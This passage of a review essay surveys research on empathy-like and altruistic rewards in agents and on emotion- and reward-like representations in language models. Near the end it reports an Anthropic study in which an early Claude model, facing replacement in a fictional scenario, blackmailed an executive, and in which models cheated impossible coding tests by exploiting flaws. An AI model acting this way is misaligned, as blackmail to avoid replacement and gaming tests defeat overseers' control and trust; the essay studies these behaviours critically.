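A gets used to B's distress, and the longer B has suffered, the more A earns at the moment of rescue. The losses and gains cancel by the time P returns to 1, so an agent that maximised its total reward would gain nothing by waiting. However, this agent has no value function. Its learning rule strengthens the connections behind its recent actions in proportion to the current reward, so the size of the reward at the moment of rescue matters more than it otherwise would.

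In the rescue experiment, A loses 1 point for each step and earns 10 for reaching its own goal. Another square on the grid restores B to its normal state. A can visit both, so it sacrifices only the points it loses on the extra steps. In one run, A was close to its own goal when B got into trouble. It turned back, rescued B and then finished its task.

Zhao and colleagues varied A's "empathy" by inhibiting more or fewer of its emotion neurons. They trained A for 2,000 episodes and counted the rescues in every ten. When the neurons for negative emotion fired at 95% of their full rate, A rescued B in all ten episodes. At 70% it did so in five to nine, at 45% in three to six, and at 10% in none. Agents with moderate empathy mostly helped when the rescue square was nearby.

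The paper also reports that empathy correlates with "altruistic preference", as it does in people, but this correlation follows from the design. The researchers define altruistic preference as the dopamine reward's share of the total reward, and inhibiting the emotion neurons directly reduces the dopamine reward. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about human psychology. The rescue counts are more informative, because they show that A started to help when the dopamine share passed 0.473. At that share, relief was worth about 9 points, compared with 10 for A's own goal.

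### A partner that pretends to suffer

Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when B can fake its expressions, which the partners in Yoshida and Man's simulations could not do. B showed distress half the time when it was safe and wandered back into trouble after each rescue. Over ten trials of 100 steps each, an agent with 95% empathy carried out 124 genuine rescues and 63 false ones, and reached its own goal in only four trials.

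The researchers then had A check B's surroundings as well as its colour, to judge whether B was really in danger. A no longer fell for any false alarms and reached its goal in all ten trials. This illustrates well how cognitive empathy can guide a motive that comes from elsewhere. The check is less impressive as a defence against deception, since Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the deception was crude and a subtler one would be harder to counter.

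### Who clears the snow?

The researchers also tested the same model in a game with three agents and ten snowdrifts. When an agent clears a drift, all three receive 6 points and the agent that cleared it loses 4. An agent therefore gains a net 2 points for clearing a drift itself and 6 when another agent clears it. The researchers compared their agents with several versions of a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard learner that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

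| Agents | Average drifts cleared, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Spiking network, 0% empathy | 0.3 |
| Spiking network, 25% empathy | 1.3 |
| Spiking network, 50% empathy | 4.6 |
| Spiking network, 75% empathy | 8.4 |
| Spiking network, 100% empathy | 8.5 |
| Ordinary DQN | 4.3 |
| DQN that judges others' situations by its own values | 4.6 |
| Agents penalised for unequal rewards | 6.2 |
| Agents that share the average reward | 6.7 |

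Zhao and colleagues take these results as evidence for their model. I put more weight than they do on the first row, where the spiking agents without empathy cleared almost no snow, while ordinary DQNs with no concern for others cleared more than four drifts.

The spiking network and its learning rule therefore seem to have been worse than a DQN at pursuing the agent's own interest, but the empathy reward more than made up for this.

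The agents that share the average reward raise a similar doubt. Each cleared drift brings the group 14 points, so these agents also had an incentive to clear all ten, but they apparently failed to learn the best behaviour for their reward. The comparison therefore reflects both how well each system learned and what its designers rewarded. A DQN trained on the empathy reward would help to separate the two, but the study does not include one.

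An agent with 75% empathy often left a fully empathic partner to clear the snow. With a partner at 50%, it cleared a drift only after the partner had cleared one and shown distress at doing so. A reward for relieving distress encourages this delay, because the agent cannot earn it until somebody is distressed. Fully empathic agents kept clearing snow whatever their partners did, much like the concerned player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

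When agents could see only the nine squares around them, even the fully empathic ones cleared fewer drifts, 6.8 on average. An agent with such a narrow view might also end its shared distress by walking away from the other agent, but the number of cleared drifts does not show whether any did.

Finally, Zhao and colleagues put the model into two small humanoid robots. When a person bent one robot's arm, the other called out "Stop it!" The second robot received the first one's joint signals directly, so it did not have to recognise the injury by sight. It helped only by calling out.

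### Imagining the other's prospects

Other work from Zeng's group relies less on shared emotion. *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022) describes a spiking network that uses theory of mind, the ability to reason about others' mental states, to help other agents avoid danger. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, by Haibo Tong and colleagues, combines theory of mind with imagined rewards. Its scenario comes from a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in.

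The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It also makes up 30 random reward functions and uses its ordinary experience to estimate how well it could do under each. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be its estimate for the i-th function if it takes action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent computes two further quantities, averaged over the 30 functions:

side-effect penalty = average of max(0, Qᵢ(s, ∅) − Qᵢ(s, a))

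empathy reward = average of [Qᵢ(s other, a) − Qᵢ(s other, ∅)]

The first penalises actions that reduce the agent's own future options. The second applies the same estimates to the other's position. Someone stuck in a vat cannot move and would do badly under almost any reward function, so smashing the vat raises the estimates. The agent learns how being stuck affects the estimates by entering vats itself and staying there until the episode ends.

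Tong and colleagues trained agents with different parts of the reward removed. The table gives the share of episodes at the end of training in which the agent rescued the person.

| Position of the person's vat | Task reward only | Task and side-effect penalty | Task and empathy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the direct route to the goal | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Off the direct route | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
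| Off the route, near an empty vat | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

In the first layout, agents rewarded only for the goal nearly always rescued the person, because the vat was in their way. In the other layouts, which are a much better test, the empathy reward accounts for practically all the helping. The side-effect penalty alone made agents so careful about vats that they left the person inside.

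The penalty protected empty vats less reliably. The paper describes agents taking the long way round them, but in one layout with nobody to rescue, agents with the full reward still broke a third of the vats on average.

### Do the spiking neurons matter?

Tong and colleagues also compared ordinary units with spiking neurons, which the two earlier rescue papers did not do. They kept the reward and the network's layout but replaced its ordinary units with spiking neurons. The agents still performed well, which they call natural because the method is "essentially model independent". Agents therefore did not need spiking neurons to help in this task.

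This doesn't settle whether the spiking neurons are essential in the circuits built by Feng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, where they also produce the reward. Neither study tests the same reward without those neurons. But Yoshida and Man's self-decoder gives some reason to doubt that they are essential, because it does the same job as the mirror circuit with an ordinary network. Both work only if the other agent expresses its states in the same way as the agent observing it.

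The circuit may be more valuable as a model of the brain. The types of motor neuron that emerged in Feng and colleagues' network agree with those in two studies of people, and the model suggests how such neurons could develop. That is a reasonable goal for neuroscience, but it is separate from making machines helpful. The distinction matters because the group's wider programme for aligning AI with people includes empathy (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

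### Simulated dopamine and oxytocin

*Improving the Survival Time of Multiagents in Social Dilemmas* (Hassan, Shahid and colleagues, 2022) models dopamine and oxytocin as numbers between 0 and 10. An agent's dopamine rises when it approaches food while hungry, and rises faster when it eats. Its oxytocin falls when it moves around and stays the same when it eats. Sharing food raises both.

Each agent also has a personality, made up of a score for agreeableness and one for neuroticism. Its internal reward is

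agreeableness × [dopamine above 4 and oxytocin above 5] + neuroticism × [dopamine above 2 and oxytocin below 4]

where each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A "selfless" agent scores 0.8 for agreeableness and 0.2 for neuroticism, and a "selfish" one the reverse. Whenever any agent dies, all the agents also receive a penalty, which is larger the earlier the death occurs.

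The simulation placed eight agents on a grid with four food stores. Each agent started with 5 units of food and used 1 per minute, and each store started with 4 units and regained half a unit per minute. An agent with more than 3 units could give half a unit to the first agent in a queue of those in need. The agents were DQNs trained for 100 episodes of up to nine minutes each.

When all eight agents were selfish, the first death came after 6 minutes and 10 seconds. When five were selfless, all eight survived for 7 minutes and 55 seconds, an increase of 28%. This gain is substantial because an agent that never ate would die after five minutes, and by a rough count the total food could barely support all eight for nine minutes even if they divided it perfectly.

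However, the gain is not good evidence that the simulated chemicals helped. Only sharing raises oxytocin, so a selfless agent earns most of its reward by sharing often enough to keep its oxytocin above 5. A selfish agent earns most of its reward by keeping oxytocin below 4, so it is rewarded for withholding food. The experiment therefore compares a group in which most agents had an incentive to share with a group in which all had an incentive not to.

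A fairer baseline would give agents only the penalty for deaths, which already gives them a reason to keep others alive. Another would reward sharing directly, without the chemicals. Hassan and colleagues tested neither, and they report only one survival time for each group. The chemicals could still affect learning, because they act as a fading memory of the agent's recent actions, but the researchers did not measure this.

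The biological basis is also weak. Hassan and colleagues follow a book by the business writer Simon Sinek in classing dopamine as a "selfish" chemical and oxytocin as a "selfless" one. Experiments do not support such a clear division. Mice need dopamine release to comfort each other, and oxytocin did not make men learn faster on a stranger's behalf.

### Moods

A mood can change how an agent behaves without adding to its reward. In *Mood Modelling within Reinforcement Learning*, Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues added a mood to Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns the value of actions from experience. Without punishments or other external incentives, their self-interested agents learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by working together but can each play safe alone. Feehan and Fatima (2024), in *I don’t want to play with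 you anymore*, also report that moods encourage cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, helps explain why this is possible. Ordinary learners sometimes fail to settle on mutual cooperation even with partners like themselves, particularly if they always choose the action that currently looks best. Both players would earn more by cooperating, so a mood that sometimes makes them choose differently can benefit both without making either care about the other.

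Collins (2025), in *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, describes agents whose mood-like states switch them between ways of acting. Each agent has a stable preference for its own welfare or the group's, and a valence that rises and falls with its recent results in a negotiation game. An agent becomes more likely to act spitefully, trying to get ahead of its opponent, after poor results, and more likely to accept outcomes that reduce inequality after good ones.

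Groups with these states had significantly less inequality than groups with stable preferences alone, across several mixtures of personalities. This is useful to a designer who wants fairer outcomes, but the agents need not be kind to produce it. If losing agents compete harder and winning agents give way, the gap between them will tend to shrink. Less inequality also does not mean that the group as a whole became better off.

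Collins also reports a model closer to guilt, in which agents subtract a penalty from their own reward when they fail to help despite little loss or risk to themselves. In a foraging game, agents with the penalty learned the best cooperative strategy from less experience than ordinary learners did. But Collins and his co-authors designed the game so that sharing could leave each agent better off than pure selfishness, and they wrote rules specific to that game for when an agent ought to help. The experiment suggests that guilt can speed up the learning of cooperation that already benefits the agent, but does not show whether guilt would make an agent help at a lasting loss to itself.

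## Multi-agent simulations that produce helping without an emotion signal

Some designs give an agent a reason to help without simulating hunger, pain or mood. The agent estimates how well another agent is doing from that agent's position, behaviour or score, and includes the estimate in its own objective. If these agents help as readily as agents with emotion-like rewards, affect is not necessary for helping, though it might still make helping easier to learn or better targeted. Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and some of the methods are now baselines for newer ones.

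### Trading places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an agent loosely on the golden rule. The agent learns an ordinary value function Q for its own future reward. To judge how another agent is doing, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the two have swapped positions, and looks up its value in Q. A second value function, which chooses the actions, learns to predict

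β[r + γ max Q(next state)] + (1 − β)γ max Q(next state, places swapped)

Here β is a selfishness weight between 0 and 1, and "max" means the value of the best available action. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN.

Both terms use Q, which is calculated on the assumption of selfish behaviour from the next step onwards. The agent therefore weighs the other's interests one step at a time and does not plan a series of considerate actions. It is probably better suited to avoiding an immediate harm than to carrying out a long rescue.

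In the first test, a robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it kept running, up to 500. When they collided, the one that had been above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed. If the cat was harmed, it left the room, which removed the only danger to the robot. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly and survived for less time, but eventually found a way to survive without harming it. A plain penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also reduced the harm, but the designer had to think of that penalty in advance, whereas the empathic robot generalised from the harm the cat could do to it.

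In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. Each collector got 1 point for their first battery and 0.1 points less for each successive one. One collector taking all nine would get 5.4 points, whereas a five–four split is worth 7.4 in total. The split was most equal at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

Bussmann and colleagues ran each method only five times. They also programmed the swap by hand, and it worked even when the cat was out of the robot's sight. The larger problem is that the method treats whatever rewards the robot as good for others too. They give the example of a robot that gets reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would not benefit a cat.

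*EMOTE* (2023) relaxes this assumption by looking for a state in which the agent would behave as the other one does. If an agent that eats green pellets sees another heading for red ones, it values red pellets for the other as it values green ones for itself. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) keeps the original assumption but does not use the swap. Each agent sees what happens to the others, receives only its own reward, and uses a model of that reward to estimate theirs. When the agents' reward functions differ, the estimate is only the reward the agent itself would get in the other's place.

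### Inferring what the other wants

Another approach is to learn the other's goals from its behaviour. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's actions to rewards that would explain them. Their agent then learns from a mixture:

sympathetic reward = β × own reward + (1 − β) × L × other's inferred reward

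The number L scales the inferred reward weights so that their total size matches the agent's own. The selfishness β changes with the situation:

β = 1/(1 + e^(−cρ))

To get ρ, the agent subtracts the return it can expect itself after the action from the return the other can expect, then divides by the largest such gap that any of its available actions could have produced. The designer sets c, which controls how strongly β responds to ρ. With c = 1, β is 0.5 if both expect the same return, 0.27 if the other is worse off by the largest possible gap, and 0.73 if the agent is worse off by that much. The agent therefore gives more weight to the other when the other is worse off, and more to itself when it is worse off.

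The adversarial task was a version of Pacman with one ghost, which chased Pacman 80% of the time. Pacman earned 10 points per pellet and 100 for winning, and lost 500 if the ghost caught it. After eating a power pellet, it could also earn 50 points by harming the ghost. Sympathetic Pacmen harmed the ghost less often than selfish ones and won more often. The researchers suspect that always avoiding the ghost is an easier policy to learn. If so, sympathy required no sacrifice in this game, which makes the game a weak test of helping.

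In the assistive task, each agent had to collect pellets of its own colour. Only the learning agent could open a door, and it received a small penalty of 1 point for doing so. In one layout, the other agent was locked in behind the door. In the second, one of its pellets was behind it. Selfish agents had no incentive to open the door. Sympathetic agents opened it and still finished their own task, although they opened it somewhat less often in the second layout, where the benefit came later. Agents with some fixed values of β opened the door more often but completed their own task less often.

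The learned weights mostly followed the intended pattern. With c = 1, β averaged 0.27 when Pacman harmed the ghost and 0.86 when the ghost killed Pacman. The second figure is above the ceiling of 0.73, which suggests that the agent sometimes mispredicted the results of its actions.

Behaviour can show that somebody prefers tea to coffee without showing how much they care. Scaling by L fills this gap with the assumption that both agents have equally much at stake overall. A homeostatic drive does indicate how much an agent has at stake, at least when comparing agents with identical bodies, because it grows with need.

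An observer may also confuse what an agent wants for itself with what it does for others. Someone who always carries a colleague's bags may want to help or may want the exercise. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model each agent's reward as its own interest plus an altruism level times the average interest of the others. They prove that even an observer who knows everyone's altruism level can infer the agents' own rewards from behaviour in a single group only up to a shaping reward that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Observing each agent in two groups that affect it differently enough removes this ambiguity. When they built altruistic agents from estimates that had not separated the two motives, some of the resulting policies were adversarial.

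### Aversion to inequality

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioural economics. With N players, player i learns from

rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] × sum of max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] × sum of max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other players and e is a fading total of each player's recent rewards. The first penalty applies when others are ahead and the second when the player itself is ahead. Hughes and colleagues call them simplified models of envy and guilt, but each is only a difference between scores.

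The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one of five players has a recent total of 10 and the rest have 0, the leader loses 0.5 points to "guilt" and each of the others loses 12.5 to "envy".

The researchers tested the two penalties separately in two games for five players. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which brings no reward. Ordinary learners failed. When all five players had the guilt penalty, two of them regularly cleaned, and the group's total reward rose sharply. The envy penalty did not help, since penalizing an idle player does not make cleaning more attractive.

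In Harvest, apples grow back only near uneaten apples, so the group has to leave some uneaten. Guilt helped a little, and envy helped a lot. One envious player among five was enough, because it fined players who took too many apples. Each fine took 1 point from the player who imposed it and 50 from its target, so the group lost a great deal of reward to fines.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the timing of the inequality penalty. A selfish learner struggles to connect eating an apple with a bare orchard hundreds of steps later, whereas the penalty arrives almost immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its advantage disappeared, so it works partly as a shaping reward.

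Two smaller experiments show that an agent that dislikes inequality can reduce it by helping the worse-off or by harming the better-off. In one, a player held all the apples and could press a button to send its uneaten apples to a partner in another room. Ordinary learners had no reason to press it, but players with the guilt penalty did, although they could only lose apples by doing so. The guilt experiments of Collins and his co-authors did not demonstrate this kind of help at a lasting loss. In the other experiment, the poorer player could press a button that destroyed the richer one's apples. Envious players pressed it, though they gained no apples by doing so.

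Equal scores are also a questionable goal when players differ in what they can do. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) uses inequity aversion as a baseline in these asymmetric games and tries to correct the incentives it creates.

### Which selection produces concern for others?

Hughes and colleagues chose the form of their penalties by hand. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used evolution to find the reward in the same two games. Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a very small reward network, which turned all five players' recent rewards into a bonus for that agent. The policy network learned within each game, while the reward network changed slowly, through mutation and selection across a population of 50.

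| Who plays together | How evolution selects reward networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | No reward network | Almost no reward in Cleanup, early depletion in Harvest |
| Random players | By each agent's own score | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Players of similar cooperativeness | No reward network | No better than random players without one |
| Players of similar cooperativeness | By each agent's own score | Very good in both games |
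| Random players sharing one reward network | By the whole group's score | Very good in both games |

The second row, the natural way to set up such a search, fails because an agent whose bonus makes it clean the water produces apples that others eat. Its score falls behind theirs, so selection removes its reward network from the population.

Sorting players by cooperativeness solves this because those who clean then share the apples with others who clean. Sorting requires an honest measure of cooperativeness. The experimenters used the number of cleaning steps in Cleanup and how far a player's score fell below the average in Harvest. The shared reward network works without such a measure. All five players in a game have the same reward network, which is selected by their total score, so a network cannot spread by making one player exploit the rest. The policy networks were still selected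 by individual scores. This arrangement did as well as the hand-built inequity aversion.

In Cleanup, the evolved reward function only had to make other players' rewards rewarding to an agent, while Harvest needed a more complicated function, perhaps to discourage overeating.

Singh and colleagues hold that the best reward function is the one that brings the highest fitness. By that standard, rewarding agents for concern for others was best in these games only when cooperators could find each other or when fitness was measured for the group.

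### Helping without knowing the goal

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) rewarded a helper for giving another agent, the leader, more choice. This approach is meant for cases where the helper cannot see the leader's rewards and has no time to infer them. They argue that most goals become easier to reach with more options open, so a helper can be useful without knowing the leader's goal.

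They measured choice in three ways. The simplest counts the states the leader can reach within n steps. The second uses entropy, a measure of how widely the leader's possible states are spread. The third requires the least computation and is based only on the leader's next move. It gives 2 bits of choice when the leader is equally likely to take any of four moves, and zero when the next move is certain.

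In a small grid, the helper could stand on a switch that held a door open for the leader. It learned to do so when it looked far enough ahead and did not discount the future too steeply. In a second grid, the leader's apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor. With a suitable horizon, the helper kept out of the way. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, it stood at the entrance and permanently blocked the leader from the apple, because the leader would have had few options in the dead end.

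An earlier method, which maximises the other agent's empowerment (roughly, its control over its future), had the same problem. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested it with horizons from 1 to 12 steps, and the helping agent both opened the door and left the corridor clear only when the horizon was 2 steps.

Choice-widening helpers did better in larger tasks. In a foraging game that required two agents to collect each apple, the helper did about as well as one that received the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three such helpers shielded the leader from three pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers shared its reward. The likely reason is again timing, since the shared reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the leader, while the choice score gave the helpers feedback at every step.

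In these two games, the helper had more information than the method's premise suggests, because the researchers computed the leader's choice directly from its policy instead of having the helper estimate it from observation. They also used the one-move measure, which is low for a leader that knows exactly where it is going, so a helper could in principle raise the score by leaving the leader undecided. The helpers also had no task of their own to give up.

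A newer study, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), adds a bystander, who starts trapped in a corner while an assistant serves one user. The assistant learned not to remove the box that trapped the bystander, because doing so never helped the user. Assistants that inferred the user's goal neglected the bystander even more than those that maximised the user's empowerment. Whichever way its reward is computed, an assistant trained to help one agent doesn't learn to help others unless the designer includes them in the reward.

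### How much concern is enough?

Albarracin and colleagues built Prisoner's Dilemma agents that can be used to measure how much weight on another's payoff produces lasting cooperation. Their model uses active inference, a framework in which agents choose actions to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In this game, that mostly amounts to maximising the weighted payoff, where λ is the weight on the other player's payoff.

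If the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, cooperating scores better than defecting when

λ > (p + 1)/5

This extends the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 to partners whose next move is uncertain. The agents choose with some randomness, so in simulation the change is steep but not abrupt. The table shows how often both players cooperated over 100 rounds when they had the same λ.

| λ of both players | Agents that learn about their partner | Agents that do not |
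|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

Mutual cooperation therefore becomes the usual outcome at around 0.4 and dependable somewhat above 0.5. Learning about the partner helps near the boundary.

The threshold varies with the payoffs. In a simplified version of the model, players with λ = 0.3 both cooperated in 78% of rounds under the standard payoffs and in 17% under another set. The figures for pairs with unequal λ are less certain. For an agent with λ = 0.2 and a partner with λ = 0.7, one analysis gives 49% mutual cooperation and another about 2%, possibly because their models of the partner differed.

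A concerned agent (λ = 0.6) kept cooperating with a player that always defected, even though it predicted the defections almost perfectly. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ depend on how much concern the partner seems to have, but they have not tested this. They also point out that any architecture that separates prediction from valuation should give the same result, so the cooperation does not depend on active inference.

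### Comparing the designs with affective ones

All these designs make another agent's situation affect what the agent tries to achieve, but they need different information to do so. Experiments have shown exploitation only for inequity aversion, individually evolved rewards and the fixed payoff weight. The other entries in the last column follow from how the designs work.

| Design | What it must know about others | Who could exploit it |
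|---|---|---|
| Trading places | Their position, and what it would be like to occupy it | Someone whose position looks worse than it is for them |
| Inferred reward | Their actions over many episodes | Someone who acts as if they wanted more than they do |
| Inequity aversion | Everyone's recent rewards | Players without the guilt penalty |
| Evolved social reward | Everyone's recent rewards | Selfish players, unless selection favours groups |
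| Choice-widening | Their likely movements | Someone who would use the extra options to do harm |
| Fixed payoff weight | Their payoffs and past moves | Anyone who always defects |

Affective designs with a fixed coupling weight share the last weakness. Affective and plain designs differ more clearly in the information they use. Yoshida and Man's later agents and the spiking-neuron rescuers read a companion's expression, which the companion may be able to fake. Inequity-averse agents read everyone's true score, which nobody can fake in the simulation but is rarely visible outside one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed perfect knowledge of others' rewards and propose replacing it with something an agent could observe locally, such as a smile or a frown. An emotional signal could therefore help an agent judge how another is doing, even if a plain number would motivate helping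 equally well.

Studies of plain designs, which have no emotion signal, usually compare them with other plain designs. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), for example, compares its reward with selfish agents, agents that share the average reward and inequity-averse agents. Of the experiments described so far, the snow-clearing game of Zhao and colleagues comes closest to testing affective and plain designs on the same task. The fully empathic agents cleared the most snow, but they also had a different network and learning rule, so the cause is unclear. A fair test would use the same learning algorithm with both kinds of reward and give feedback equally often. The frequency of feedback matters because in the tag game a substitute signal worked better than the leader's actual reward, apparently just because it arrived more often.

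## Language models: dopamine-like neurons, pain-like states and emotion rewards

In most of these simulations the designer wrote the reward, so it was already clear what the agents had learned from. Researchers who study affect in language models usually take a trained model instead and search it for activity that resembles reward, emotion or pain.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing, then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, to answer as a helpful assistant. As the model processes and generates text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called its activity. A direction is a pattern across that list. Researchers can find a direction by comparing the model's activity on two kinds of text, and can then add it to the activity ("steering") to see whether the output changes.

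Work of this kind can support three different claims. The first is that a model represents a state, so an observer can detect the state from the model's activity. The second is that the state affects behaviour, so changing the activity changes what the model does. The third is that the state served as the reward in training. A model trained on thousands of novels will represent grief whether or not that representation affects its answers, and the representation could affect its answers even if the model was never rewarded for relieving grief. A language model would be comparable to Yoshida and Man's agents only if the third claim were true, and that claim has the least evidence.

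### Neurons that track the chance of a right answer

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) looked for value and prediction error inside models that were mostly solving maths problems. In the paper, a neuron is one number in a layer's list. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of a half-finished solution is the chance that the model will reach the correct answer.

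Xu and colleagues trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict this chance from the activity of one layer. Then they removed the probe's inputs, beginning with those it weighted least. The predictions hardly got worse even when fewer than 1% of the neurons were left. They call these remaining neurons value neurons.

These predictions are only modestly accurate before the model has written anything. Given one problem that the model would solve and one that it would fail, the probe ranked them correctly about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Ranking by question length alone was correct 62% of the time, and for one of the four models it was more accurate than the probe on both sets. At the end of an answer, the probe ranked pairs correctly more than 80% of the time in most cases.

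Disabling the neurons had a much larger effect. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. Accuracy on a set of hard maths problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers they tried. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%, and zeroing the neurons that a standard pruning method rates as most important left it at 65.8%. Zeroing the value neurons in one layer also lowered accuracy on easier maths (from 93.0% to 52.8%) and science questions (from 82.2% to 66.2%), while scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points.

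Xu and colleagues consider this preliminary evidence that the neurons are specifically related to reward. They warn that the selected neurons may overlap with those that carry unusually large values, so zeroing them could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to reward. The contrast with factual recall may also reflect length, since a worked solution has many more steps where the damage could cause a mistake than a short answer does.

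The positions of the value neurons overlapped across three sets of questions far more than expected by chance. They also overlapped between two models that different teams had trained from the same base model. These overlaps suggest that the neurons are not specific to one dataset, but they are equally consistent with both models having inherited the neurons from the base model.

To find "dopamine neurons", the researchers split each solution into paragraphs. At every break, they had the model finish the solution several times and counted how often it succeeded. If 30% of the attempts succeed before a paragraph and 80% after it, the paragraph has a prediction error of 0.5 (with no discounting). The researchers trained a second probe to predict these errors from the model's activity, and again a small fraction of the neurons was enough. The activity of one such neuron peaked when the model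 found a key step and dipped where its logic went wrong. The probe was trained and tested only on paragraphs with errors larger than 0.3 in either direction, so it is less clear how well it predicts smaller errors.

They then used the probe to guide new solutions. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidates, the probe scored them, and the model continued from the one with the highest score. Average accuracy over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing a candidate at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each one was to be correct. The probe beat the best alternative for each model by 4 points on one model and by less than 1 point on the other two.

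The name "dopamine" correctly describes what the probe predicts, a change in expected reward. Zeroing the value neurons in early layers also stopped later dopamine neurons from tracking the error, so the dopamine signal seems to depend on the value signal, as the formula for δ implies. But in an animal, dopamine changes what the animal learns and how hard it will work. Xu and colleagues used their signal to choose among candidate paragraphs, not to train the model, and they did not show that the model uses it to learn. Almost any system that can recognise a good step in a proof will contain some information of this kind. The signal also concerns only whether an answer is right, so it gives the model no stake in anyone's welfare.

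### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion. To compute what they call an emotion vector, they averaged the model's activity over the stories for one emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that also varied in neutral text.

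The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user mentions that they took Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varies between versions of the message. As the dose becomes dangerous, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had no preference between two activities, adding "blissful"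 to one would lead the model to pick it about 77% of the time, and adding "hostile" would reduce that to about 15%.

Anthropic's shorter account, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports more striking effects on harmful behaviour. In a fictional scenario, an early version of the model worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The released model rarely blackmails anyone. The two vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks with impossible requirements, where a model can pass the tests only by exploiting a flaw in them.

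The emotions did not always have the effects their names suggest. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Some of the extra cheating under "desperate" came with calm, methodical reasoning and no sign of emotion in the text, so a developer who read only that text would have missed the cause.

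These experiments are good evidence that the vectors influence behaviour, but they do not show a drive like hunger. Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persists in the model's activity through a conversation. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, no matter whose it is. The "desperate" vector was active when the model read the executive's pleading emails, and again when it decided to blackmail him. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor whose understanding of a character shapes the performance. On this account, steering with "desperate" leads to blackmail because desperate people in human writing resort to such acts.

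The vectors offer only weak evidence of empathy. When a user describes a loss, the model represents sadness, which counts as cognitive empathy. A "loving" vector is also active just before the model replies, and the user's distress could be causing this state, which could then shape the reply. But "loving" rose in all twelve scenarios the researchers tested, including a baby's first steps and a quiet afternoon with a cup of tea, so it may reflect general warmth more than concern for someone who is suffering.

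### A direction for pain

In *The Pain Axis* (September 2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported a pain direction in 25 freely available models from five families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used 200 sentences. Half described pain from physical injury, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, or repeated failure. The other half, the controls, described fear, anger, disgust, bad events, harmless bodily sensations or neutral facts. The pain direction is a model's average activity on the pain sentences minus its average on the controls, after removing patterns that varied a lot among the controls.

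In the more natural set of sentences, a pain sentence scored higher on this direction than a control sentence 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Sentences about painless injuries scored in between, so the direction also reflects injury to a small extent.

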